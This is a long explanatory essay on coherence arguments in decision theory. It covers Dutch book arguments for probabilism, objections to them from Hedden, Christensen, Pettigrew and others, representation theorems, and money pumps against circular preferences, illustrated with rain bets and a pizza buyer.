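# Coherence arguments and inconsistent agents: what the theorems assume and how far expected utility still applies

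## Beliefs, credences, preferences and the demand that they cohere

Coherence arguments in philosophy and decision theory conclude that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and that its preferences rank options by expected utility. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. An option's expected utility is an average of how good its possible results are, weighted by how likely the agent thinks them. In the best-known arguments, an agent who breaks these rules can find each of several bets or trades acceptable even though taking them all leads to a sure loss.

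Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, wrote the founding paper, "Truth and Probability", in 1926. He remarked in passing that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could "have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". Philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant this to prove, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), made the betting idea the foundation of a theory of probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the maximisation of expected utility from conditions on preferences between lotteries. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), did the same for choices where the agent is not given the probabilities. Writers on AI later used these results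 to predict how advanced systems will behave.

### Three kinds of conflict

A full belief is a yes-or-no attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Full beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have just overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. One can spot this fault without knowing anything about the person's cooking.

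A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. If someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, tomorrow's weather won't make that credence true or false, so the definition of inconsistency does not apply to it. But credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain add up to 1.01, which breaks the probability axioms. Following de Finetti, philosophers call such credences incoherent. Preferences are incoherent, in a related sense, when they break the axioms of expected utility theory. The standard example is someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

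People easily equate incoherent credences with inconsistent beliefs, and have from the start, since Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. They may be right, but the claim needs an argument. If someone's full beliefs are inconsistent, at least one must be false, and this follows from what belief is, without any appeal to bets or choices. Incoherent credences need not involve a false belief, since the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.41 may have no full belief about tomorrow's weather. Criticizing those credences requires a further premise about what credences are for, usually that they guide action.

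Having good reasons for a belief is also different from having coherent beliefs. A belief is reason-supported if the agent's evidence or other reasons favour it, whether or not it fits the agent's other beliefs. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. The last belief is the reason-supported one. The other two entail that he can fly, but it would be odd to say that this alone gives him a reason to think so. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that if entailment from an unsupported belief were enough, every belief would support itself, since every proposition entails itself. On one common view, then, consistency requires only that Ali give up at least one of these beliefs, and his evidence determines which. An unsupported belief can also be consistent with all of the agent's other attitudes, as when a baseball fan honestly overrates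 the evidence that the Orioles will win today.

Some philosophers define attitudes as incoherent when, whatever the agent's situation, at least one of them must lack good reasons. An apparent counterexample is a case where the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a proposition, and therefore either 0.4 or 0.39 in its negation. An agent who adopts 0.61 for the proposition and 0.4 for its negation has two permitted credences, but they add up to 1.01 rather than 1. One can reply that evidence is never this permissive, or that such evidence supports a range and no exact number. Neither reply is obviously right. If the example holds, an agent's credences can each fit the evidence and still be incoherent together, so a defence of coherence cannot simply appeal to the importance of following the evidence.

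### Credences and bets

Write Cr(A) for an agent's credence in a proposition A. The probability axioms are these:

- Cr(A) is never negative.
- Cr(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a sentence such as "it will rain or it will not" that is true by its logical form.
- Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that Cr(not A) = 1 − Cr(A), because exactly one of A and not A is true. A coherent agent with credence 0.6 in rain therefore has credence 0.4 in no rain.

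Stronger versions of the axiom about tautologies require the agent to give credence 1 to every logical truth, or to every necessary truth, including those of mathematics. Philosophers call full confidence in all of these truths logical omniscience. The axioms as usually read require it, and no human has it.

Connecting credences with losses requires prices. An agent's betting quotient for A is the price it treats as fair for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, meaning the price at which it is equally willing to buy or sell. An agent who buys at 0.6 gains 0.4 if A is true and loses 0.6 if A is false, and larger stakes scale these amounts up. A world here is a complete way things could be, which settles every bet under discussion. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose in every world. The name comes from bookmakers,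 who called a book "dutch" if it was certain to lose, according to Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955).

The Dutch book theorem is that there is a Dutch book against any agent whose betting quotients break the probability axioms. For two of the axioms, one bet is enough to exploit a violation. If the agent prices a ticket on a tautology at 0.9, a bookie buys it for 0.9 and collects 1, so the agent loses 0.1 in every world. If the agent prices a ticket at −0.2, it will pay someone 0.2 to take it and owe that person another 1 if the proposition is true. Exploiting a violation of the addition rule takes three bets, on A, on B and on "A or B". Each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's own numbers, so the agent sees nothing wrong with any of them on its own.

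The Dutch book theorem alone would not give anyone a reason to be coherent, because coherent agents might be open to Dutch books too. The converse theorem rules this out by showing that if an agent's betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses in every world. Lehman and Kemeny proved it independently in 1955. Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), described the axioms as necessary and sufficient for a set of fair betting quotients.

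Whether the converse holds depends on which version of the tautology axiom one adopts. "Nothing is both red and green all over" is not a tautology, though it could not be false. An agent can therefore satisfy the weakest version, price a ticket on that sentence below 1, and lose for certain to anyone who buys it. No actual person satisfies the version that protects against every sure loss.

Both theorems are about prices. Inferring credences from those prices requires further assumptions, and so does concluding that an agent is irrational because somebody could inflict a loss on it.

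### Preferences and expected utility

A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over worlds, of the credence in each world times the utility of the outcome there:

EU(act) = Σ Cr(world) × u(outcome of the act in that world)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. Only the weather matters, so two possible worlds, rain and no rain, are enough. Suppose the walker has credence 0.3 in rain. A dry stroll with free hands has utility 10, a wet one 0, and a stroll with the umbrella 8 in either weather. Leaving the umbrella at home then has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes it. If the credence in rain dropped below 0.2, the walker would leave it behind.

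Why should anyone choose by this formula and not by some other? The answer that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave starts from preferences alone and puts four conditions on them:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.
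- Independence: if the agent prefers B to A, it also prefers a lottery with B among its prizes to the same lottery with A in B's place.

Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. This looks wrong to many people when they first meet it, even though they would accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying axioms like these can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the probabilities are given as part of the lotteries. If an agent's preferences over a sufficiently rich set of lotteries meet the four conditions, the agent has a utility function such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Preferences that break any of the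 conditions have no such function.

The proof measures the utility of an option by comparing it with lotteries. For example, someone choosing a holiday might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by looking for the lottery between those two that the person finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales. If we had chosen 1 and 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4.

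Completeness and transitivity alone would give much less. They are enough to rank a finite set of options and number them in order, but averages of those numbers mean nothing. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the top option's number from 5 to 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

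Savage's theorem recovers the credences as well. Someone who strictly prefers a prize if a coin lands heads to the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage extended this idea with a longer list of axioms, under which preferences over acts determine a single credence function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

A money pump is the equivalent of a Dutch book for preferences. It is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves the agent with what it started with, minus a payment. Money pump arguments are usually directed at agents with circular preferences.

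### Being coherent and being describable as coherent

A representation theorem is a conditional claim that preferences fit expected utility if they obey the axioms. It can support either a norm or a model, depending on which premise is added. Adding that rational preferences obey the axioms gives a norm, a claim about how an agent ought to be. Adding that a particular shopper's or animal's preferences obey them gives a model, a claim about how that agent in fact behaves. Proof that shoppers make cyclic choices would refute the model but not the norm, and even a perfect argument for the norm would not show that any shopper meets it.

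Savage drew this distinction and compared his axioms with logic. Logic describes people's beliefs only roughly. Someone who believed every consequence of the axioms of mathematics would know the ten-thousandth digit of pi and have no need to study mathematics. People value logic mainly as a check on their own beliefs, and Savage wanted his axioms chiefly for the same purpose, "to police my own decisions for consistency". In defence of the axioms, he said that when he was shown that he had preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he learned that his beliefs contradicted each other, and found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He admitted that he had no real refutation for someone who felt no such discomfort and preferred to follow their own taste over a theory.

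Dutch books and money pumps are meant to improve on that by showing that even a person who feels no discomfort has something to lose. Several philosophers, including David Lewis and David Christensen, doubt that the loss itself makes incoherence irrational. The loss is nearly always hypothetical, and only a bookie with full knowledge of the agent's mind could inflict it. They take it to be a symptom of some deeper fault. If they are right, that fault still has to be explained.

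An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices fit expected utility maximisation. It does not need to calculate anything, or contain any state that corresponds to the credences and utilities used to describe it. A good fit also does not prove that the agent is choosing well, because there are many ways to have coherent preferences, and presumably not all of them serve the agent's own ends.

The difference between coherence as a norm and coherence as a model is clearest in an agent whose beliefs or preferences conflict. If the agent states probabilities, its arbitrage profit can measure how exploitable it is. This is the largest gain a bettor can guarantee against those probabilities, per unit of total stake. An agent that no one can exploit may still not be describable by one credence function and one utility function, since it may be safe merely because it refuses to bet. If no such pair describes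 the agent, one candidate is a collection of fragments, parts of its belief state that are each consistent and that each guide action only in some contexts.

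## A bettor whose probabilities sum to more than one, and what the Dutch book assumes

Suppose a bettor has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. Her credences sum to 1.2, but the probability axioms require them to sum to 1. Her fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is 0.60, and so is her fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. A bookie sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so she collects 1.

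| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both tickets | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The bookie can do this knowing only her two prices, without a weather forecast. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookie would instead buy both tickets from her, and she would receive 0.80 and owe 1.

### From her beliefs to her loss

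The arithmetic is undisputed, but deriving the table from the bettor's beliefs requires four assumptions: that exactly one of the two propositions is true, that she values money linearly, that she would accept together any bets she would accept separately, and that her credences determine the prices at which she will bet.

In classical logic, exactly one of "it will rain" and "it will not rain" is true, so only one of the bettor's two tickets pays. If both paid, she would collect 2 for her 1.20, and the bookie would lose 0.80. Philosophers have also worked out betting arguments for other logics.

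The assumption about money is much less secure. A price measures what a ticket is worth to her only if each extra unit of money matters to her as much as the last. With large bets, she may fear ruin or lose sleep. With small ones, she may feel what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Medium-sized stakes may avoid both problems, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this leaves fewer situations in which anyone could inflict the loss. Timing also matters, because someone who sells a ticket gets the money now and pays out later, if at all, so selling at 0.60 can be more attractive than buying at 0.60. The usual remedy is to state the bets in units of utility, but a bookie cannot pay in utility directly.

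A set of bets can be unacceptable even if each bet in it is acceptable. The encyclopedia's example is a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He might stake 2 dollars on either of two wagers for the chance of winning a newspaper to read on the ride, yet refuse to take both and risk walking home, because his last 2 dollars matter more to him than the other 2. The rain bettor could refuse to add up her bets even if she cares equally about every unit of money. Having bought the ticket on rain, she could notice that adding a ticket on no rain would guarantee her 1, and offer only 0.40 for it. She would then pay 1 in total and lose nothing. This would be a strange way for her to bargain, because the ticket she already holds doesn't change what the new one would add, whether or not it rains. But the Dutch book works only if she may not bargain this way.

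Most of the dispute has been over the link between credences and prices. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this link Ramsey's Thesis and states it as a requirement of rationality. If an agent has credence c in a proposition, and a ticket pays S if the proposition is true, she must buy the ticket at any price below c × S, must refuse it at any price above c × S, and may do either at exactly c × S.

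Many sensible people never bet, so the rule doesn't describe how people behave. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to avoid this problem in 1976 with forced betting, in which the agent has to post her odds and an opponent then chooses the stakes and the side. Posting 0.6 and 0.6 would be foolish against an opponent out for profit. That gives her a reason to post different odds but leaves open what she should believe, because she could post 0.5 and 0.5 without changing her credences.

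### The same credences yield a sure gain

A fair price also applies to selling, so suppose somebody buys both tickets from her at 0.60 each. She takes in 1.20, pays out 1 whatever the weather, and keeps 0.20.

The philosopher Alan Hájek used such "Czech books" to parody the usual argument. If an agent's prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a gain, and if her prices obey the axioms, no set does. The parody's conclusion is that everyone ought to break the axioms.

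Hájek also showed how to repair the original argument. It considers only bets at exactly the agent's fair price, but a sensible bettor will also take a bet at a better price. Once those bets count, coherent agents can have sure gains too. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly buy the two tickets at 0.40 each and gain 0.20 whatever the weather. Coherent agents still never accept a set of fair or favourable bets that loses for certain, so only the sure loss is unique to incoherent agents.

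That restores the asymmetry, but it doesn't show that incoherence is bad for any particular bettor. A bettor would profit from credences of 0.6 and 0.6 if the bookies she met were always eager to take the losing side. If those credences are a fault whichever bookies she meets, the fault must lie in how she evaluates the bets, before anyone offers her one.

### One option with two values

Ramsey seems to have thought so. Just before his remark about the cunning bettor, he wrote that the choices of someone whose credences broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The rain bettor is a clear case. Anyone who holds both tickets is certain to receive 1 tomorrow. She values that payoff at 1 if the bookie offers it outright, but at 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 if the bookie offers it as a pair of tickets. The 0.20 she loses is the difference between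 her two valuations of the same option.

Brian Skyrms defended this reading of Ramsey in the 1980s, and in 1993 Brad Armendt named the fault "divided-mind" inconsistency. On Armendt's view, credences guide action, and someone who evaluates the same option in two conflicting ways is irrational even if they avoid bookies or find generous ones.

Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books, objects that an incoherent agent need not have a divided mind. Someone who is less than certain of a proven theorem may have just one price for a ticket on it, and that price alone makes her incoherent. Someone who is equally confident of every proposition gives every ticket the same price. The rain bettor is a better example for Armendt, but she has a price only for each ticket and for a certain 1, and the figure of 1.20 appears only if a pair of tickets is worth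 the sum of their separate values. If she insisted that each ticket was worth 0.60 to her and the two together 1, she would have given one value to each thing on offer. Armendt answers that values do generally add up, and that the argument may assume this.

David Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that Ramsey and Armendt put the fault in the wrong place. On their reading, the bettor has inconsistent preferences. That is a fault in her beliefs only if having a credence consists, at least partly, in having certain preferences, which Christensen finds hard to believe. He imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, and it would be a strain to say that the fault lay in how it would choose if it ever came to want anything.

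He also finds a tension in the view that belief and preference are identical. The axioms are interesting as a norm only if people can break them, for instance by strongly believing P without being confident enough of "P or Q". But if someone can hold a belief without holding another belief that should accompany it, they can presumably also hold it without the preference that should accompany it, in which case belief and preference are not identical.

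### Versions without preferences

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to explain the fault as an ordinary logical one. On their account, having credence 0.6 in rain means regarding 0.60 as the fair price for a ticket on rain, whether or not one wants to bet. The bettor therefore regards both of her prices as fair, but they can't both be, because two fair bets can't together guarantee that one side loses. So at least one of her judgements of fairness is false, just as at least one of a set of inconsistent full beliefs is false.

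Vineberg doubts that having a credence involves judging certain bets to be fair. A person may have no concept of a fair bet, or may know that her own credence would be an unfair price. For example, she may be 0.5 confident of a mathematical claim but know that the right price for a ticket paying 1 if it is true is either 1 or 0. Bets that are fair individually may also be unfair as a set unless money measures what they are worth to the bettor. Howson and Urbach hoped to avoid relying on utility by explaining fairness through a basic notion of advantage. Patrick Maher argued in 1997 that this fails, and it is hard to say what makes a bet advantageous without mentioning what the bettor wants.

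*Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* makes the link looser. A credence of 0.6 "sanctions" a price of 0.60 as fair, meaning that, other things being equal, it justifies the agent in regarding the price as fair. She may never form that judgement, just as people often fail to draw conclusions that their beliefs support. Christensen then argues that if someone could work out how to exploit certain odds without knowing anything about the weather, there is something wrong with those odds, and that if a single set of beliefs sanctions all of them, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

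Maher had two main objections to this. One was that Christensen never says which other things must be equal. If the bettor's sure loss results from their not being equal, there may be nothing wrong with her beliefs. The other was that the argument needs a further principle, that beliefs which sanction each of two bets also sanction the two combined. Credences that violate the addition law can violate this principle too, and a defender can't support the principle by appealing to that law, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

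Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, replied by narrowing the argument to what he called simple agents, who care only about money and value every unit of it equally. This removes the vague clause about other things being equal. It also removes the most obvious reason why individually good bets might be bad together, which is that having one thing can change the value of another. A second roast duck, for example, is worth less than the first. Since every dollar is worth the same to a simple agent, the outcome of one bet never affects the value of another. Christensen concludes that if a simple agent's credences justify each of several bets that together lose money, the credences are defective.

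Maher's question about addition arises here too. Suppose a simple agent has credence 1/3 in P and 1/3 in not-P. Her credences sanction selling a ticket on each for 1/3, so she receives 2/3 and must pay out 1. A sceptic can agree that these prices make a bad combination and still deny that anything is wrong with the beliefs behind them. Christensen admits that he relies here on an intuition that beliefs ought to fit together in some way. He thinks people who have never considered the addition law, or have no view on it, could share that intuition, so he does not consider the argument circular.

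Simple agents don't exist, but Christensen uses them to diagnose defects in credences, because their plain tastes make such defects easy to see. He sees no reason why a defect should go away when someone with the same credences also cares about music or friendship.

Vineberg thinks this step fails. Credences justify a bet only together with preferences, so the example shows a defect only in the combination of the two, and the same credences might be harmless in an agent who wanted other things. She adds that a simple agent surrounded by generous bookies would get more of the only thing it wants by being incoherent. This second objection does little damage to Christensen, who never claimed that incoherence costs money. The first is harder to answer. His imaginary agents without preferences do suggest that the fault lies in belief alone, but they do so by appealing directly to intuition, without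 any bets. If that appeal succeeds, it isn't clear what the Dutch book adds.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, brings the argument closer to logic in another way. Sentences are logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true however one interprets their non-logical words. Similarly, she counts an agent as incoherent if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses however one interprets the claims. The rain bettor is incoherent by this test, because whatever claim replaces "it will rain", a ticket on it and a ticket on its negation still cost 1.20 together and pay 1. A bet against "nothing is both red and green all over" is also sure to lose, but that loss would no longer be certain if "red" and "green" meant "round" and "heavy". This explains why the rain bettor's mistake looks like a logical one and that bet does not. But the test still depends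 on which bets the agent would accept as fair.

### Expected utility from both credences

All of these versions take it that a credence of 0.6 in rain goes with a price of 0.60. Brian Hedden challenged this in 2013. Philosophers already have a general theory of how credences should guide choices, which is that agents should maximise expected utility, and he saw no reason to make a special rule for bets. Suppose that the bettor is offered a ticket on rain at price q. If it rains she gains 1 − q, and if it doesn't she loses q. She has a credence for each case, so she should use both:

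EU(buy) = 0.6 × (1 − q) − 0.6 × q = 0.6 − 1.2q

Refusing the ticket has an expected utility of 0, so she should buy only if q is at most 0.5. At 0.60, buying the ticket has an expected utility of −0.12, so she turns it down. She turns down the ticket on no rain for the same reason. If the bookie cuts both prices to 0.50, she may buy the pair, but then she pays 1 and gets 1 back.

Hedden defended applying expected utility to incoherent credences against the objection that an average needs weights that sum to 1. He argued that the formula still gives a number when the weights sum to something else, and that weighing each outcome by one's confidence in it is just as natural in that case.

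No set of bets on the weather would guarantee her a loss. A bet that gives her a if it rains and b if it does not is worth 0.6a + 0.6b to her, so she accepts it only if a + b is at least zero. However many such bets she takes, her total for rain and her total for no rain also sum to at least zero, so they can't both be negative.

Hedden worked out a more complicated example with three worlds. The agent has credence 0.7 in the first world and 0 in each of the other two, but 0.8 in "the first or the second". In the full example, she has credence 0 in every proposition that is false in the first world and positive credence in every proposition that is true there. She therefore never accepts a bet that loses in the first world, so no set of bets she accepts can lose in all three. Wroński and Godziszewski, in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, later specified a class of incoherent agents who, they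 argue, are immune to the classical Dutch book.

In general, expected utility makes the fair price of a ticket on A

Cr(A) ÷ (Cr(A) + Cr(not A)),

which equals Cr(A) only if the two credences sum to 1 (or if Cr(A) is zero). Hedden calls the requirement that they sum to 1 Negation Coherence. The usual Dutch book argument relies on it as soon as it sets the bettor's price at 0.60, and so do the versions in which her credence merely sanctions that price.

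Pettigrew gives one example that favours Hedden's rule for prices over Ramsey's Thesis and another that favours Ramsey's Thesis. In the first, someone has credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation. Under Ramsey's Thesis, she should pay £98 for a ticket worth £100 if the proposition is true. She would be risking £98 to gain £2 while being as confident of losing as of winning, and Hedden's limit of £50 seems far more sensible. In the second, Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry tomorrow, but Esther's credence in rain is 0.99 and Dima's is only 0.01. By Hedden's rule, both should pay anything up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, because neither gives any weight to the case in which she loses. Yet most people would find it reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99 because she thinks rain very unlikely.

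### Whether the argument proves consistency or presupposes it

The charge of circularity is strongest for the bettor textbooks use to introduce the argument. Her credences in rain and no rain don't sum to 1, but expected utility justifies her prices of 0.60 only for someone whose credences do. In her case, the premise about prices assumes what the argument was meant to prove, that credences should sum to 1.

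The argument accomplishes more against agents with other faults. Suppose three candidates are in an election, and a voter has credence 0.3 that Red will win, 0.3 that Blue will, and 0.8 that one of those two will. Suppose her credences in each proposition and its negation sum to 1, so that her prices are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.80 even by Hedden's rule. A bookie sells her a ticket on "Red or Blue" for 0.80 and buys tickets on Red and on Blue from her for 0.30 each. The payouts cancel whoever wins, and she is 0.20 poorer. Hedden's objection doesn't help her, though she could still decline to add the bets together.

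Pettigrew makes the best case that the Dutch book argument can avoid circularity. His milder suggestion is to permit incoherent agents to follow either Ramsey's Thesis or expected utility. On this view, the rain bettor may pay 0.60 for each ticket but does not have to, and credences that even permit a sure loss are irrational. Someone convinced by Hedden will deny that she may pay 0.60.

His bolder suggestion accepts Hedden's rule and gives up on Dutch books. What is wrong with buying both tickets, Pettigrew says, is that another option, refusing them, is better in every world. An incoherent agent can make that mistake without accepting any bad set of bets. His theorem applies to the rain bettor. Suppose that she is certain it will either rain or not, and has to choose between two options with these utilities:

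- Option A gives 11 whatever the weather.
- Option B gives 10 if it rains and 9.5 if it does not.

A is better whether or not it rains. Its value doesn't depend on the weather, so she calculates it from her credence in "it will rain or it will not", and gets 1 × 11 = 11. For B she uses her credences in rain and in no rain, and gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 11.7. So she picks B.

Pettigrew proves that agents who calculate in this way always rank the better option higher only if their credences are those of a coherent agent, perhaps all multiplied by the same positive number below 1. An agent with credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in no rain and 0.6 in "rain or no rain" would meet this condition. To rule out such agents, he brings back Ramsey's Thesis only for bets on a proposition when the agent has some credence in it and none in its negation. Dima's refusal looked reasonable for this kind of bet.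 An agent with credence 0.6 in "rain or no rain" and 0 in its negation would then sell a ticket on it for 0.60 and have to pay out 1.

But the rain bettor prefers B only because she evaluates the two options in different ways. If she considers the two kinds of weather separately for A as well, she gets 0.6 × 11 + 0.6 × 11 = 13.2, and picks A. Pettigrew recognises that the method matters, and gives an example in which a man has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but only 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without it, and 0.3 in each of the two dry cases. The man has to pay £4 either for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains or for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. If he uses the two broad propositions, the ticket on rain is worth 2 to him and the other 0. If he uses the four narrower ones, the ticket on rain is worth 0 and the other 2. Hedden would blame the man's credences for this. Pettigrew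 finds it more natural to conclude that maximising expected utility is sometimes permitted but not required.

If the rain bettor always calculates expected utility by summing over complete worlds, she never makes the mistake. Every expected utility she calculates is 1.2 times what it would be with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so she ranks all options exactly as a coherent person with those credences would. No one can exploit her. She is an as-if maximiser, because a single probability function describes her choices even though the credences she would report are incoherent.

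Pettigrew's argument therefore relies on an assumption close to Ramsey's. A bettor who gets 11 for the sure thing by one calculation and 13.2 by another is letting its value depend on how she describes it. Anyone who thinks a rational agent wouldn't do this has already accepted a consistency requirement, before considering any Dutch book. The Dutch book can then show that person how much the requirement rules out, including sets of credences that look harmless one at a time, like the voter's. For someone who doesn't accept the requirement, the only reason it gives to avoid such credences is the risk of losing money to an unusually well-informed bookie. On balance, the argument presupposes that a rational agent values options consistently and extends that requirement to her credences.

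If anything is wrong with the bettor who always calculates over complete worlds, it must be her credences, since her choices are faultless. The other popular defence of the axioms, which Pettigrew calls the Accuracy Dominance Argument, is about credences alone. It scores each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50, so the coherent pair is always closer to the truth. The argument doesn't depend on betting prices, but it does depend on squaring the distances, because without squaring both pairs score exactly 1.

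## A buyer whose preferences run in a circle, and what representation theorems assume

The rain bettor's trouble came from her credences, but preferences can conflict even when nothing is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a buyer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

A seller is about to hand the buyer a slice of mushroom pizza, and offers to make it pineapple for one cent. The buyer prefers pineapple, so he pays. Before he takes the slice, the seller offers to swap it for onion at no charge. He prefers onion to pineapple, so he accepts. The seller then offers to swap the onion for mushroom, also for free, and he accepts because he prefers mushroom to onion. He now has the slice he was originally going to get, and he is a cent poorer. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because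 the buyer would have done strictly better by refusing every swap.

If the buyer would pay more than a cent for each of the three swaps, the seller can charge him a cent per swap and then start again. A hundred rounds would cost the buyer three dollars.

No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give the onion slice a higher number than the pineapple slice, and the pineapple slice a higher number than the mushroom slice, so onion's number would be higher than mushroom's. But he prefers mushroom to onion, which requires the opposite. Adding probabilities doesn't change this, because the expected utility of getting a slice for certain is just the utility of that slice. There are six consistent strict rankings of the toppings, and any of them would keep him from paying to go round in a circle, but the argument gives him no reason to choose one over another.

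### When the pump works

The pump works only if the buyer considers each offer on its own. If he knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the seller will leave as soon as he refuses one, he can reason backwards. At the last offer he would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting onion means ending up with mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he keeps the pineapple. He hasn't been exploited, because he has paid a cent for a topping he likes better.

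Foresight doesn't protect him from a more persistent seller. Suppose she will make exactly three offers, whatever he answers, each time offering the topping he prefers to the one he has for a cent. He knows he will accept the last offer, whichever slice he is holding, so if he refuses the second, he will finish one place further back in the circle, with a topping he likes less than the one he would get by accepting. The same reasoning applies to the first offer. He accepts all three, knowing what will happen, and ends up with his original slice and three cents less.

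He could still protect himself by resolving never to take back a slice he has already given up. Neither seller could then return him to his original slice with less money. But if he still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when he considers each pair alone, no utility function describes those preferences.

### What a representation theorem says about him

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a representation theorem applies only to agents whose preferences obey its constraints. These normally include transitivity, which the pizza buyer violates, so the theorem assigns him no probabilities or utilities.

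Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out a utility function for the buyer, but it doesn't show that he will lose money or which coherent agent he most resembles. *There are no coherence theorems* lists results that people have called coherence theorems and argues that none states that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The money pump argument has to show separately that the buyer is liable to do so. It supports only the ban on circular preferences, and the other axioms, such as completeness, need their own arguments.

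Many real people don't meet the theorem's conditions either. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people reliably broke the independence axiom. They also cite work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on preference reversals, which suggests that people habitually break transitivity. In a more everyday example, many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

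Meacham and Weisberg argue against rescuing expected utility by supposing that these shoppers get a special satisfaction from cheap groceries. If utility includes every habit and impulse, they say, it is only what remains of preference after belief has been factored out, so it is trivial to say that people maximise it. They also reject the weaker claim that expected utility is a good approximation, because they think rival theories at the same level of abstraction predict choices better, though they acknowledge that some researchers disagree.

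Their more fundamental objection is that an agent can satisfy the axioms without having the credences and utilities the theorem assigns. One can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, is hit on the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain course of action would put her there, yet he prefers one that keeps her safe. Because his preferences still satisfy the axioms, the theorem assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

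Some philosophers would deny that Holmes's new state of mind is possible, because they think having credences and utilities partly consists in having the preferences that go with them. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption about minds, which the theorem doesn't provide.

The same gap affects the argument that people ought to maximise expected utility. If preferences ought to obey the axioms, it follows only that people ought to be representable as maximisers. Suppose Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking his whisky but prefers to pour it down the sink. As long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser who disapproves of drinking, he meets every requirement the argument establishes.

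To close the gap, a defender can add the premise that any probability and utility functions the theorem provides are the agent's real credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise fails however one reads it. If it is an empirical claim, there is no evidence for it, because psychologists have never studied agents whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. If it is a definition, the norm of maximising expected utility becomes useless, because anyone who has credences and utilities in the defined sense already follows it, and it doesn't apply to anyone who lacks them.

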